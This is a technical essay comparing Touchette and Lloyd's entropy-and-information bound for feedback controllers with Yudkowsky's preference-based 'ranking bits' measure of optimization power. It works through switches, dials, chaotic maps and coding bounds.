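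In this case I(Y;A) is also 0.21 bits. Someone who knows that the controller left the switch alone can be 99 percent sure that it is on, while someone who knows that the controller flipped it has no idea whether it is on. All the information that the action had about the initial state is now information about the final state, and none of it has reduced the entropy of the switch. With a worse sensor, one with an error rate of 20 percent, the controller raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.72 bits, so it would be better never to flip the switch.

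### The efficiency ratio

Touchette and Lloyd measure how well a controller uses its information by the ratio

η = [ H(Y) under blind control − H(Y) under sighted control ] / I(X;A)

They call a controller optimal if η is 1. For the fair switch, η is 1 at every error rate except 50 percent, where it is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. For the uneven switch with a 10 percent error rate, η is 0 if the blind controller always keeps.

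However, if "blind control" means the best blind policy from the actual start, this definition allows efficiencies above 100 percent. In the box with 1,024 cells, the ratio would be about (6 − 1)/1 = 5, or 500 percent. Touchette's thesis avoids this by defining the numerator as H(X) − H(Y) − B, so that, by the theorem, η is at most 1. But with B taken over the distributions that the controller encounters, which gives 9 bits, the same controller scores (9 − 9)/1 = 0, although its one bit of information was very useful. Neither version satisfactorily measures how useful information is to a controller whose actions suit some starts much better than others.

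The two versions agree when every action changes entropy by the same amount, whether a blind or a sighted policy takes it. For that case, Touchette and Lloyd prove that a controller is optimal exactly when I(Y;A) = 0. This follows from the exact equation above, because the bracket then equals the constant B and the only possible loss is I(Y;A).

### Proportional controllers

Many real controllers push a system back toward a target by an amount proportional to its estimated distance from it. Touchette and Lloyd study a simple version with the target at zero:

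Y = X − A

where A is the sensor's estimate of X. Here X can be any real number, so sums in the definition of entropy become integrals. Each action shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, so B is again zero.

Their first sensor, which is coarse-grained, divides the line into cells of width Δ and reports the midpoint of the cell that contains X. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width ε that consists of a whole number of cells. The sensor then supplies log(ε/Δ) bits. The controller shifts every cell onto the same interval around zero, so Y is uniformly distributed over a width Δ, and the entropy falls by log ε − log Δ, which is also log(ε/Δ). For example, a sensor that distinguishes eight cells supplies 3 bits and allows a reduction of 3 bits. The controller is optimal because it moves every cell to the same place, so the final position does not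 reveal which action it took.

The second sensor adds Gaussian noise Z to the true value. Let X have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance P, and let the noise have variance N. The controller subtracts X + Z from X, which leaves −Z. The final variance is therefore N whatever the initial variance was, and

H(X) − H(Y) = ½ log(P/N)

I(X;A) = ½ log(1 + P/N)

The entropy reduction is always smaller than the information the sensor supplies. If P is three times N, the sensor supplies 1 bit, but the entropy falls by only 0.79 bits. If P equals N, the sensor supplies half a bit and the entropy does not fall. If P is smaller than N, the controller increases the system's entropy. The gap between information and entropy reduction approaches zero only as P/N grows without limit.

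The fault lies in how the controller reacts, since it treats a noisy reading as if it were exact. Touchette and Lloyd repair it by scaling down the correction:

Y = X − γA, with γ = P/(P + N)

The final variance is now PN/(P + N), and the entropy reduction is ½ log(1 + P/N), which equals the mutual information. When P is three times N, the gain γ is 3/4, and the reduction rises from 0.79 bits to 1 bit. The value γA is the best estimate of X given the reading. Subtracting it leaves the estimation error, which for Gaussian variables is independent of the reading, so I(Y;A) is zero. Both controllers have the same sensor and the same mutual information, and differ only in how they use the reading.

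### Holding a chaotic system in place

The switch and the proportional controllers start from systems that stay put unless something acts on them. Touchette and Lloyd also tested the theorem on a system that generates uncertainty at every step, the logistic map:

x′ = r x (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, x′ is its value one step later and r is a parameter. For many values of r above about 3.57 the map is chaotic, meaning that trajectories that start close together soon separate. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast. On average, a small interval of starting points stretches by a factor of e^λ at each step, so its entropy grows by λ nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

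If x is exactly at the map's fixed point x*, it stays there, but any small deviation grows. A method by Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke keeps x near this point by adjusting r slightly, in proportion to the measured deviation, whenever x comes close enough. In one simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50 and off at step 150. The entropy of a large group of trajectories dropped rapidly when the controller started, stayed low while it ran, and rose again as soon as it stopped.

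The theorem predicts how low that level can be. Suppose the controller holds x within an interval of width ε, and a coarse-grained sensor locates it within a cell of width ε_m. The sensor supplies ln(ε/ε_m) nats. A blind controller can only let the interval stretch, so Touchette and Lloyd set the blind term to −λ*, where λ* is the Lyapunov exponent at the target. In the controlled regime the entropy is steady, so the reduction at each step is zero:

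0 ≤ −λ* + ln(ε/ε_m), and therefore ε ≥ e^λ* · ε_m

The controller can't confine x more tightly than one sensor cell after a step of stretching. Touchette and Lloyd estimated ε from about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target points and a range of sensor precisions. The last column of the table gives the smallest ratio ε/ε_m that the inequality allows.

| Target x* | Parameter r | λ* (nats per step) | Smallest ε/ε_m |
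|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7218 | 3.5950 | 0.1745 | 1.19 |
| 0.7284 | 3.6825 | 0.3461 | 1.41 |
| 0.7356 | 3.7825 | 0.4088 | 1.51 |
| 0.7455 | 3.9290 | 0.5488 | 1.73 |

All the measured intervals were above the predicted minimum, most only slightly, so with a coarse-grained sensor the method uses nearly all its information. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the remaining gap to two approximations: they treated the final distribution as uniform, and they used a single Lyapunov exponent although r varied slightly from step to step.

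With a Gaussian sensor of noise variance N, the same reasoning gives a minimum variance for x of (e^(2λ*) − 1)N. The measured variances were well above this minimum, as expected from a proportional controller that doesn't correct for noise in its readings. They still grew in proportion to N, but at the rate the formula would give for a more chaotic system.

The simulations tested the approximations and showed how close a practical method comes to the limit. The inequality itself is a theorem and did not need confirming. The value −λ* is an approximation that holds only for narrow intervals. A chaotic map has an equilibrium distribution that it leaves unchanged, so the maximum over all starting distributions is at least zero. With that value, the theorem would imply only that ε is at least ε_m. The sharper prediction depends on restricting the maximum to the narrow distributions that the controller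 encounters.

The chaotic map also shows that a controller may need a steady supply of information just to keep entropy from rising, between 0.25 and 0.79 bits per step for the four targets. In continuous time, dividing I(X;A) by the length of the step does not give a usable rate, because the mutual information does not shrink as the step gets shorter. Touchette and Lloyd therefore count only the new information that the latest measurement adds to the history of past actions. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the information a controller uses in continuous time to the entropy rate of the uncontrolled dynamics. When the system and an explicitly modeled controller are in a steady state, the controller must create mutual information as fast as the system's own motion destroys it. If the controller operates at a fixed temperature, this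 flow of information also sets a minimum rate at which the controller gives off heat.

### Information that goes to waste

The theorem gives an upper bound, so a controller can have a great deal of information and achieve little. *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

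A player who sees all five bits can copy them and reduce the output entropy from 5 bits to zero. But a player who sees all five and flips every bit before entering them never matches the computer's string, so the output entropy stays at 5 bits. I(X;A) is still 5 bits, because the computer's string can be recovered exactly from the action. Entering 11111 every time without looking would do better, reducing the entropy by 0.06 bits.

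A blind player can reduce entropy by at most 1 bit in this game, because a fixed guess can merge only one string with 00000, and merging two outcomes removes at most 1 bit. The reduction reaches 1 bit when the computer picks only between those two strings, with equal probability. If a player instead sees the first few bits of a uniformly random string, copies them and fills in the rest with ones, the mutual information equals the number of bits seen. The theorem implies that this number is at least the entropy reduction minus 1.

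| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | none |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | none |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | none |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | at least 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | at least 4 bits |

The first three bits of information together reduce entropy by less than 1 bit, and the fifth reduces it by a further 2.83 bits. Partial information helps little here because an almost correct guess has the same effect as a completely wrong one.

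*Proof Explained* gives two ways to get a better estimate for the player who sees four bits. The first is to observe the player's guesses as well as the outputs. The proof gives the stronger inequality I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y|A) − B, which raises the lower bound on the player's information from 1.17 bits to 3.06. But someone who can record both the initial strings and the guesses can usually calculate the mutual information directly. The second is to change the initial distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information.

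The estimate becomes exact if a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. No blind policy can then reduce entropy from any start, so B is zero. With strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits again removes 4 bits of entropy, and the theorem now implies that the player has at least 4 bits of information, which is the true value. The theorem is most informative when blind policies can do little to reduce entropy and the observer can choose starts that suit the policy.

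Touchette mentions more ordinary reasons why real controllers lose information, such as sensors that cover only part of the system, noisy measurements, and actuators with limited reach. If a thermostat closes half the gap between the actual and desired temperature in each step, the spread of possible temperatures halves and entropy falls by 1 bit per step. An infinitely precise thermometer would supply unlimited information, but the reduction would still be 1 bit.

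### Inferring information from behavior

Alfred Harwood and Alex Altair, whose reading of the theorem *Proof Explained* sets out, use it to infer a controller's information from its behavior. Rearranged, the theorem is

I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − B

If the right side is positive, the controller's actions must carry information about the state of its surroundings. Harwood and Altair regard this as a selection theorem, a result of the form "anything that performs this well must have this property". Unlike many such results, it applies to any controller that achieves a reduction above B, even if the controller isn't optimal.

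The inference is valid, but the observer needs to know quite a lot. Entropy is a property of a distribution, so the observer has to see many runs or know the distributions in some other way. Calculating B also requires knowing what every available action would do from every state, including actions the controller never takes. The inference works in only one direction, because a controller that stays below B may have no information, or it may have plenty, like the player who enters the negated string.

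The model also assumes that the controller has no access to the randomness in the dynamics except through X. Suppose a machine ignores a switch's old position and sets a new one by tossing a coin. A controller sees the toss and reverses the result when it comes out off, so the switch always ends up on. If the switch was equally likely to be on or off before, its entropy falls by one bit, even though the controller has no information about the old position and every blind policy leaves the switch random. This does not contradict the theorem, because the controller's action depends on the coin toss, which the model leaves out. The theorem would apply only if X included the toss.

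A controller can also get this information without measuring the system at the time. Touchette describes one that calculates the system's present state from its past state and laws of motion. This controller's actions share information with X, just as a measuring controller's do, so it counts as sighted.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the controller responds correctly to what it knows. The player who copies the five-bit string and the player who negates it both have 5 bits of information about the initial state, but only the first has a policy that suits the rules of the game. *Proof Explained* lists proving a similar theorem about a policy's knowledge of the dynamics as an open problem.

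## Which count needs a preference ordering

Mutual information is the same whether a player copies a string or negates it. Entropy is likewise the same whether a device always gives its owner the best outcome or always gives the worst. Ranking bits differ between the two devices, but only because they are calculated from a preference ordering.

### The relabeling argument

A short argument shows why no quantity in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can tell success from its opposite. It has three premises:

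1. Relabeling the outcomes changes neither entropy nor mutual information.
2. Reversing a preference ordering amounts to relabeling the outcomes.
3. A measure of success must change when success turns into failure.

It follows that neither entropy reduction nor mutual information measures success.

The first premise follows from the two definitions. H(Y) is a sum with one term for each outcome, and each term depends only on that outcome's probability, so swapping the names "on" and "off" only reorders the terms. I(X;A) is a sum over pairs of state and action, so renaming states or actions only reorders its terms too. The blind maximum B doesn't change either, because every blind policy leaves the same entropy under the new names.

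The eight-position dial illustrates the second premise. Suppose one owner prefers higher settings and another prefers lower ones, so the second ranks position k where the first ranks position 9 − k. Any policy has a mirror image that ends at 9 − k whenever the original ends at k. The two policies have the same entropies, but if the original serves the first owner well, the mirror image serves that owner badly.

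Ties complicate this step. In the puzzle with six equally bad states, reversing the ordering makes them equally good, and no renaming turns one ordering into the other. The conclusion still holds, because the formula for entropy doesn't use an ordering, so its value is the same whichever ordering the owner has.

The first premise needs a restriction for continuous variables. Stretching the scale of a continuous variable changes its entropy, but shifting or reflecting the scale does not. A thermostat that holds a room within half a degree of 40 °C therefore reduces entropy as much as one that holds it within half a degree of 20 °C.

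A real device may be unable to carry out the mirror-image policy. Suppose a switch starts on or off with equal probability, and a device can only leave it alone or force it on. Any fall in entropy then means that the switch is on more often. An observer who knows how the device works and what its owner wants can therefore read the fall as success if the owner wants the switch on, or as failure if the owner wants it off.

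### A controller that steers to the worse state

In the controlled-NOT system, a controller can only keep or flip a switch. Suppose the switch is equally likely to start on or off, and its owner wants it on. One controller flips the switch whenever it is off. Another has its wires crossed and flips the switch whenever it is on, so it always leaves the switch off. A controller whose sensor is always wrong does the same.

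Both controllers reduce entropy by 1 bit using 1 bit of information, so both are optimal under Touchette and Lloyd's definition. But the first controller scores 1 ranking bit and the second scores 0.

The gap widens with more outcomes. Suppose a controller reads the eight-position dial, which is equally likely to start in any position, and can turn it any number of steps. If it always turns the dial to the same position, it removes 3 bits of entropy using 3 bits of information, whichever position that is. For an owner who prefers higher settings, the ranking score rises from 0 bits for position 1 to 3 bits for position 8. If the designer had picked the target position at random, the expected score would be 1.09 bits, the same as for an untouched dial.

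Every policy, however precise or erratic, has a mean of 1.09 ranking bits when averaged over all possible untied orderings of eight outcomes, because each outcome takes each place in equally many orderings. Without some idea of what the owner wants, an observer has no reason to expect a perfectly reliable controller to score higher than no controller.

### Entropy as a chosen objective

In their 2000 paper, Touchette and Lloyd wrote that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy". They still considered the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite, because holding a system in a definite state or on a definite path means bringing it from high entropy to low. This is right for narrow targets, but the crossed-wire controller is fully able to limit entropy and still fails.

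Touchette and Lloyd are more explicit in the closing remarks of their 2004 paper, where they explain that they chose entropy because it measures dispersion and uncertainty, and that other applications may call for other quantities. In optimal control theory, the designer picks a quantity to minimize, such as the distance to a target point or the energy consumed, and looks for the permissible controls that do so while keeping the system suitably stable. Like a utility function, such a quantity contains more than a preference ordering. Touchette and Lloyd also mention goals stated as a target distribution.

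Even the direction in which entropy should move is up to the designer. Touchette and Lloyd mention destabilization and mixing as possible aims, and a machine that stirs paint succeeds by raising the entropy of the pigment's position. (Their text proposes maximizing the entropy reduction in such cases, but by their own definition it should be minimized.)

Someone can prefer low entropy, but a ranking of outcomes cannot express that preference. A person who cared only about low entropy would be indifferent between a switch that is certainly on and one that is certainly off, since both have zero entropy, but would prefer either to a switch set by a coin toss. But a utility function that rates "on" and "off" equally gives a coin toss between them the same expected utility as either one. So no utility function over outcomes can reproduce this preference, and neither can an ordering, which contains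 less information than a utility function.

In physics, low entropy can be useful whichever state results. Touchette and Lloyd calculate that if a controller repeatedly lowers the entropy of a system in contact with a heat reservoir at temperature T, it extracts k_B·T·ln 2 of heat per bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Their theorem therefore limits how much heat Maxwell's demon can convert to work. An engineer who wants only the work doesn't need to rank the states of the gas. Touchette and Lloyd add that this link to energy depends on a law of thermodynamics, but their theorem does not.

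### Two kinds of entropy

If ranking bits need an ordering and entropy does not, it may seem odd that Yudkowsky called his measure an entropy. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he described it as the negentropy of a system "relative to a preference ordering". Negentropy is the amount by which an entropy falls short of its maximum. A commenter could not see which formula he had in mind, but there is one that fits. Let W(y) be the number of outcomes ranked at least as high as y. When all N outcomes count equally,

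R(y) = log N − log W(y)

The term log W(y) is an entropy in Ludwig Boltzmann's sense. Boltzmann described a gas by a few overall properties, its macrostate, and took the logarithm of the number of detailed arrangements, or microstates, that fit the description. Here the description is "at least as good as y". The largest possible value of log W(y) is log N, so R(y) is a negentropy in the ordinary sense. With a general baseline, if an observer starts with the baseline distribution and learns only that the outcome was at least as good as y, R(y) is the KL divergence of the observer's new distribution from the baseline.

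The theorem uses a different entropy. The Santa Fe Institute's *entropy* entry explains that Boltzmann's entropy counts microstates, while Shannon's depends on how frequent the states are. A dial that stops once at position 7 has a ranking score of 2 bits, but it has a Shannon entropy only if someone specifies how often it would stop at each position. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* similarly distinguishes the entropy of an individual state from the Gibbs–Shannon entropy. Writers on optimization often mean the entropy of an individual state. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, for example, describes entropy as how unlikely something is and how hard one would have to fight nature to get it.

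Log W can be larger or smaller than the Shannon entropy. If a dial always stops at 7, log W is 1 bit and the Shannon entropy is zero. If the dial is equally likely to stop at any position, log W averages 1.91 bits and the Shannon entropy is 3 bits.

Each microstate belongs to exactly one of Boltzmann's macrostates, but Yudkowsky's sets are nested, so position 8 belongs to "at least as good as 7", "at least as good as 6" and every larger set. Reversing the preference ordering replaces these sets with others. The set for position 7 grows from 2 positions to 7, so log W rises from 1 bit to 2.81, while the Shannon entropy of the dial stays the same.

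Yudkowsky's remark is therefore correct as long as the preference ordering is part of the definition. But a theorem about Shannon entropy doesn't apply to ranking bits just because both are called entropy. *Optimisation Measures* examines more broadly whether preference orderings could yield a useful measure of optimization, as probability distributions yielded Shannon's measure of information, and reports evidence against this.

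### The most favorable ordering

Shannon entropy can't identify the owner's ordering, but it limits how successful a policy could look under any ordering. Suppose the baseline counts all N outcomes equally, and an observer knows how often a policy produces each one but knows nothing about the owner. The policy's mean ranking bits are highest under the ordering that ranks outcomes from most to least frequent, because the most frequent outcomes then get the highest scores. Ties in the ordering could only lower the scores.

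Call the probability of the outcome in place r p_r. This outcome and the r − 1 outcomes above it each have a probability of at least p_r, and together they cannot exceed 1. So p_r is at most 1/r, which means that log r is at most log(1/p_r). The outcome in place r scores log N − log r, and averaging over all outcomes gives

mean ranking bits = log N − Σ p_r log r ≥ log N − H(Y)

The right side is the entropy shortfall, which is how far the entropy of the outcomes falls below its maximum. If the initial state is uniform over the same N possibilities, the shortfall is also the entropy reduction H(X) − H(Y). So for any entropy reduction from a uniform start, some ordering gives at least as many mean ranking bits. The two sides are equal only if the policy always produces the same outcome.

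Information theorists studying data compression have worked out how far mean ranking bits can exceed the shortfall. A one-to-one code gives each outcome its own string of zeros and ones. Most practical codes must also let the receiver split a stream of strings without separators, but this isn't necessary if every message has a marked end. The best one-to-one code gives the most frequent outcome the empty string, the next two outcomes the strings 0 and 1, the next four the strings of length two, and so on. The outcome in place r then gets log r bits, rounded down. The code's average length is therefore close to the average of log r, which is the only unknown in the formula for mean ranking bits.

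Wyner (1972), in *An Upper Bound on the Entropy Series*, proved that the average length is at most H(Y). The argument from p_r ≤ 1/r is the proof that Alon and Orlitsky (1994), in *A Lower Bound on the Expected Length of 1-1 Codes*, give for this result. They also proved that the average length is at least H(Y) − log(H(Y) + 1) − log e. It follows that, under the most favorable ordering,

mean ranking bits ≤ log N − H(Y) + log(H(Y) + 1) + 1.44

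Alon and Orlitsky's proof splits the uncertainty about the outcome into two parts: which length the string has, and which string of that length it is. There are only 2^j strings of length j, so the second part is at most the average length. The first part is the entropy of a whole number with a known mean, which is greatest for a geometric distribution and so is at most log(mean + 1) + log e. The entropy can therefore exceed the average length by at most this logarithmic amount. Alon and Orlitsky also constructed distributions that come arbitrarily close to their bound on code length, so for large entropies the bound on ranking bits is correct to within about one bit, the most that rounding can account for.

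When only n outcomes ever occur, a simpler bound is often tighter. The excess of mean ranking bits over the entropy shortfall is the average of log[1/(r·p_r)]. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

excess ≤ log(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This adapts a proof by J. G. Dunham that Alon and Orlitsky recount. The two sides are equal when p_r is proportional to 1/r. The sum grows so slowly that even with a million outcomes the excess is at most 3.85 bits. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover, in *Some Equivalences Between Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity*, had found that a one-to-one code for n outcomes can save at most log log n + 3 bits, a bound that grows similarly slowly.

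Suppose a policy produces four of eight possible outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, so the shortfall from the maximum of 3 bits is 1.25 bits.

| Probability of outcome | Score, ranked by frequency | Score, ordering reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 1/8 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Mean ranking bits | 2.30 | 0.18 |

The same policy, with the same entropy, has 2.30 mean ranking bits for one owner and 0.18 for another. Alon and Orlitsky's upper bound of 4.15 bits is uninformative in such a small example, because the maximum possible score is 3. *Minimum Expected Length of Fixed-to-Variable Lossless Compression of Memoryless Sources* (Szpankowski and Verdú, 2009) gives a sharper bound of 2.55 bits. The bound for four outcomes is 2.31 bits, almost exactly the true value of 2.30.

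Szpankowski and Verdú also studied long sequences. Suppose a policy runs n times independently, and an observer ranks whole sequences of outcomes by their probability. Unless the outcomes that occur are all equally likely, the mean ranking bits for the sequence exceed n times the entropy shortfall by ½ log n plus a bounded amount. Over a thousand runs, the ½ log n term adds about 5 bits in total. The score per run under this most favorable ordering therefore approaches the entropy shortfall as n grows.

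A similar lower bound holds for any baseline q. The observer now ranks outcomes by the ratio p(y)/q(y), which is how many times as often the policy produces y as the baseline does. If this ratio is k for outcome y, every outcome ranked at least as high has a ratio of at least k. The combined probability of these outcomes under the policy is at most 1, so their combined baseline probability, T(y), is at most 1/k, and the score is at least log k. Averaging over the policy's outcomes gives a mean of at least D(p‖q) ranking bits.

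### Inferring preferences from behavior

One objection is that, for anything that behaves regularly, this procedure finds an ordering that ranks its usual outcome highly. A rock that always rolls to the bottom of a valley gets many bits for being there. If every regular system is an optimizer, calling something an optimizer tells us only that it behaves regularly.

Yudkowsky replies with his test of description length, which the eight-outcome example illustrates. Reporting an outcome takes 3 bits without any knowledge of the policy. If sender and receiver agree on an ordering, they can use a code that takes log r bits for the outcome in place r, plus a fixed log(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) = 1.44 bits. (Lengths can be fractional when a code covers many reports together.) The average saving per report is then the mean ranking bits minus 1.44, which is 0.86 bits under the frequency ordering. Stating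 an ordering of eight outcomes takes log 8! = 15.3 bits, and the frequency ordering saves more than that in total after 18 runs. Under the reversed ordering, reports would be 1.26 bits longer on average than with no ordering.

Description length can therefore favor one ordering over its reverse, which entropy cannot. But it selects the ordering that best fits the behavior, whether or not the owner shares it. For the crossed-wire controller, that ordering would rank "off" above "on", although the owner wants the switch on.

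After enough runs, a table of the four probabilities would give a shorter description than the ordering, because it would save 1.25 bits per run instead of 0.86. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky conceded that for a single problem, stating the goal may not make the message much shorter than just stating the output.

An ordering becomes more useful when circumstances change. Suppose a device usually turns a dial to 8, and someone jams the dial so that it can't go past 7. An ordering from 8 down to 1 predicts that the device will settle for 7, but a table of how often the free dial stopped at each position doesn't predict where the jammed one will stop. Yudkowsky similarly prefers talk of optimization to a mechanical explanation when disturbing a system makes its intermediate steps hard to predict but leaves its narrow final outcome predictable. A commenter gave the example of a program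 that looks for the shortest path through a maze. An observer can predict where it will end up more accurately than which way it will turn at a particular junction. The rock in the valley fits this criterion poorly, because its path is about as easy to predict as its destination.

The observer also has to test the ordering on evidence that wasn't used to choose it. If someone ranks the positions of an undisturbed dial by how often they appear in two runs, those two runs will score 2.56 bits each on average, but later runs will average only 1.09. Yudkowsky compared this to running a business, which has to earn more than it spends. The observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to infer its preferences and some to infer its power, and the success of the remaining predictions has to more than make up for the evidence used.

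On this view, whether to attribute preferences to a system depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans by modeling their brains mechanically, without mentioning what they want. His reply explains when a preference ordering is worth using, but it doesn't establish that a system has one regardless of who is predicting it.

Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) considers a harder case. A traveler on an alien planet finds a machine with meshing gears and superconducting cables, has no idea what it is for, and still concludes that someone designed it. Yudkowsky argues that the traveler can do this without knowing the aliens' preference ordering because the machine contains solutions to problems that come up under many different goals. Hard metal keeps its shape, which helps with any goal that stays the same for a while, and gears carry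 force to wherever it is needed. The traveler is therefore assuming that the aliens' goals don't change at random from moment to moment and place to place. Someone who expected no order in those goals would find dust on a desk or a rainstorm just as plausible a design as the machine. The average of 1.09 bits over all orderings is a small example of this, because if every ordering is equally likely, no behavior is better evidence of success than any other.

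A commenter objected that even "well made" depends on the purpose. A bomb is a machine built to fly apart, so anyone who praises gears for staying together has already guessed that they are not part of a bomb. This is the relabeling argument applied to machinery. Yudkowsky admitted that the traveler starts with expectations about goals, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it shows how much the traveler's judgment depends on those expectations.

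The same assumption is explicit in formal measures. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that can be applied to a known utility function, a class of candidate utility functions or a set of variables. The user must choose one of these before measuring anything.

### Choosing which variables count

The third of these options also has a counterpart in the entropy account. The theorem needs no ordering of outcomes, but someone has to decide which variables make up the system, and that decision usually reflects what they care about.

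Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a spare bit beside it is known to be on. A device swaps their values, so the switch is now certainly on and the spare bit is random. The switch's entropy has fallen by 1 bit, the spare bit's has risen by 1 bit, and the entropy of the pair is unchanged. An engineer reports an entropy reduction of 1 bit because the switch controls something and the spare bit doesn't.

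Swapping the values of the switch and the spare bit relabels their four joint states, yet it changes the entropy of the switch. The first premise of the relabeling argument therefore applies only to relabelings within the chosen system. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the same issue about Yudkowsky's switch that saves the world. The commenter asked whether, for every mind that sees someone save the world and emit some waste heat, there might be another that sees a photon maximizer accidentally hit a switch.

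Yudkowsky went further and argued that if preferences did not separate the variables people care about from everything else, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible. That is true if the initial state is completely uncertain. Suppose an owner ranks all four joint states of switch and spare bit, and all four are initially equally likely. A reversible operation can only rearrange them, so they remain equally likely and nothing improves. The second law limits what an optimizer can do about uncertainty, but there is no uncertainty if the pair is known to start in the worst state. A reversible operation can then move it to the best state, which raises the ranking score from 0 to 2 bits while the entropy stays at zero.

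Choosing the variables specifies which differences matter, but not which outcomes are better. Suppose the owner of an eight-position dial cares only whether it ends in the upper half. A device that always leaves it at a random position from 5 to 8 reduces the dial's entropy from 3 bits to 2. If the only variable is which half the dial is in, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, which better reflects what the owner cares about. A device that always leaves the dial at a random position in the lower half produces the same figures.

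## When the two counts agree

The entropy count and the ranking count can be exactly equal if the controller aims at the owner's favorite outcome, even though entropy doesn't depend on what the owner wants.

### An exact match

Suppose a dial has 1,024 positions, numbered 0 to 1,023, and is equally likely to start at any of them. A controller can turn it any number of steps, and the dial wraps around from 0 to 1,023. The owner likes 0 best, then 1, and so on. The controller reads the position and turns the dial back to 0.

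The initial entropy is log 1,024 = 10 bits and the final entropy is zero, so the entropy reduction is 10 bits. The size of the turn reveals exactly where the dial started, so I(X;A) is also 10 bits. Position 0 is the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so the ranking score is 10 bits too.

The match depends on the dial's starting position being uniformly distributed. If the dial always started somewhere from 0 to 511, the entropy reduction and the information would drop to 9 bits, but a plain count of positions would still give 10 ranking bits. The match also depends on blind policies being unable to reduce entropy. A turn only moves the positions around, so the blind maximum B is zero. If the controller could force the dial to 0 from any position, it could achieve 10 ranking bits and 10 bits of entropy reduction with no information.

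The controller must also see the whole state and have an action that takes each state to 0. Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly observable if the controller's reading leaves only one possible state, and perfectly controllable if some action leads with certainty from any state to any other. If a system has both properties, its controller can bring it to any chosen state. Finally, this controller reaches the same outcome every time, and that outcome is the best. If it tossed a coin to choose between positions 0 and 1, its entropy reduction and information would both be 9 bits, but its mean ranking would be 9.5 bits.

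Now let the controller see only part of the state. Written in binary, each position has ten digits, and the first four show which of 16 blocks of 64 positions the dial is in. A controller that sees these four digits can turn the dial so that any block lands on positions 0 to 63, but it can't control where in the block the dial ends up. The final entropy is log 64 = 6 bits, so the entropy reduction and the information are both 4 bits. The mean ranking score is higher:

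10 − (log 1 + log 2 + … + log 64)/64 ≈ 5.38 bits

Each of the 64 best positions scores at least 4 bits, and their average is 5.38 bits. The extra 1.38 bits are luck, because the dial sometimes stops near the top of the block. An undisturbed dial averages 1.44 bits over the whole range, also by luck. Subtracting this unoptimized mean from 5.38 leaves about 3.94 bits, close to the entropy reduction.

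| Binary digits seen | Entropy reduction and information | Mean ranking bits | After subtracting the unoptimized mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.42 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.38 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.23 | 5.80 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.85 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.56 |

Subtracting luck from the raw score works well when the controller has little information and badly when it has full information. If the controller always reaches position 0, none of its success is luck, so there is nothing to subtract. The raw score matches the entropy reduction only in the last row, and the corrected score matches it exactly only in the first.

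Ties can make the counts agree again. If the owner considers the 64 best positions equally good, each scores exactly 4 bits, and the controller that sees four digits gets 4 bits on every count. The target can therefore be a set of outcomes instead of a single one, as long as the owner ranks them equally at the top and the controller always reaches one of them, each with equal probability.

### The blind counterpart as baseline

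Few real systems meet all these conditions. A more general link requires a choice of baseline, which *Measuring Optimization Power* describes only as a measure of "the unoptimized probabilities". In the model of X, A and Y, a natural baseline comes from the sighted policy's blind counterpart, a policy that takes each action just as often but without regard to the state. If a thermostat runs the heating for a third of the hours in a year, its blind counterpart also runs it for a third of the hours, chosen at random.

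Let p(y) be the chance of outcome y under the sighted policy and q(y) its chance under the blind counterpart:

p(y) = Σ p(x, a) p(y|x, a)

q(y) = Σ p(x) p(a) p(y|x, a)

Both sums run over x and a and contain the same dynamics. By the data processing inequality, D(p‖q) is therefore at most the KL divergence of p(x, a) from p(x)p(a), which is the mutual information:

D(p‖q) ≤ I(X;A)

A controller with 2 bits of information can therefore make its outcomes differ from those of its blind counterpart by a KL divergence of at most 2 bits, whatever the dynamics.

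Statisticians have used the same argument to study selective reporting. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, describe an analyst who measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight change. The correlation will probably be weaker in new data, because chance helped make it the strongest in the original data. Here the data are X, the choice of gene is A and the reported correlation is Y. Looking up the same gene in fresh data makes the choice independent of the data, as the blind counterpart does. Russo and Zou prove that the KL divergence of the reported result from its fresh-data version is at most the mutual information between the choice and the original data.

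The two sides are equal when the data processing inequality holds with equality. This happens if, for every outcome, the runs that end in it are distributed the same way under the sighted policy and its blind counterpart. On the 1,024-position dial, the blind counterpart turns by a random amount and hits 0 once in 1,024 tries on average. In those runs the turn equals the starting position, as it does in every run of the sighted policy, so all 10 bits of information show up in the outcome.

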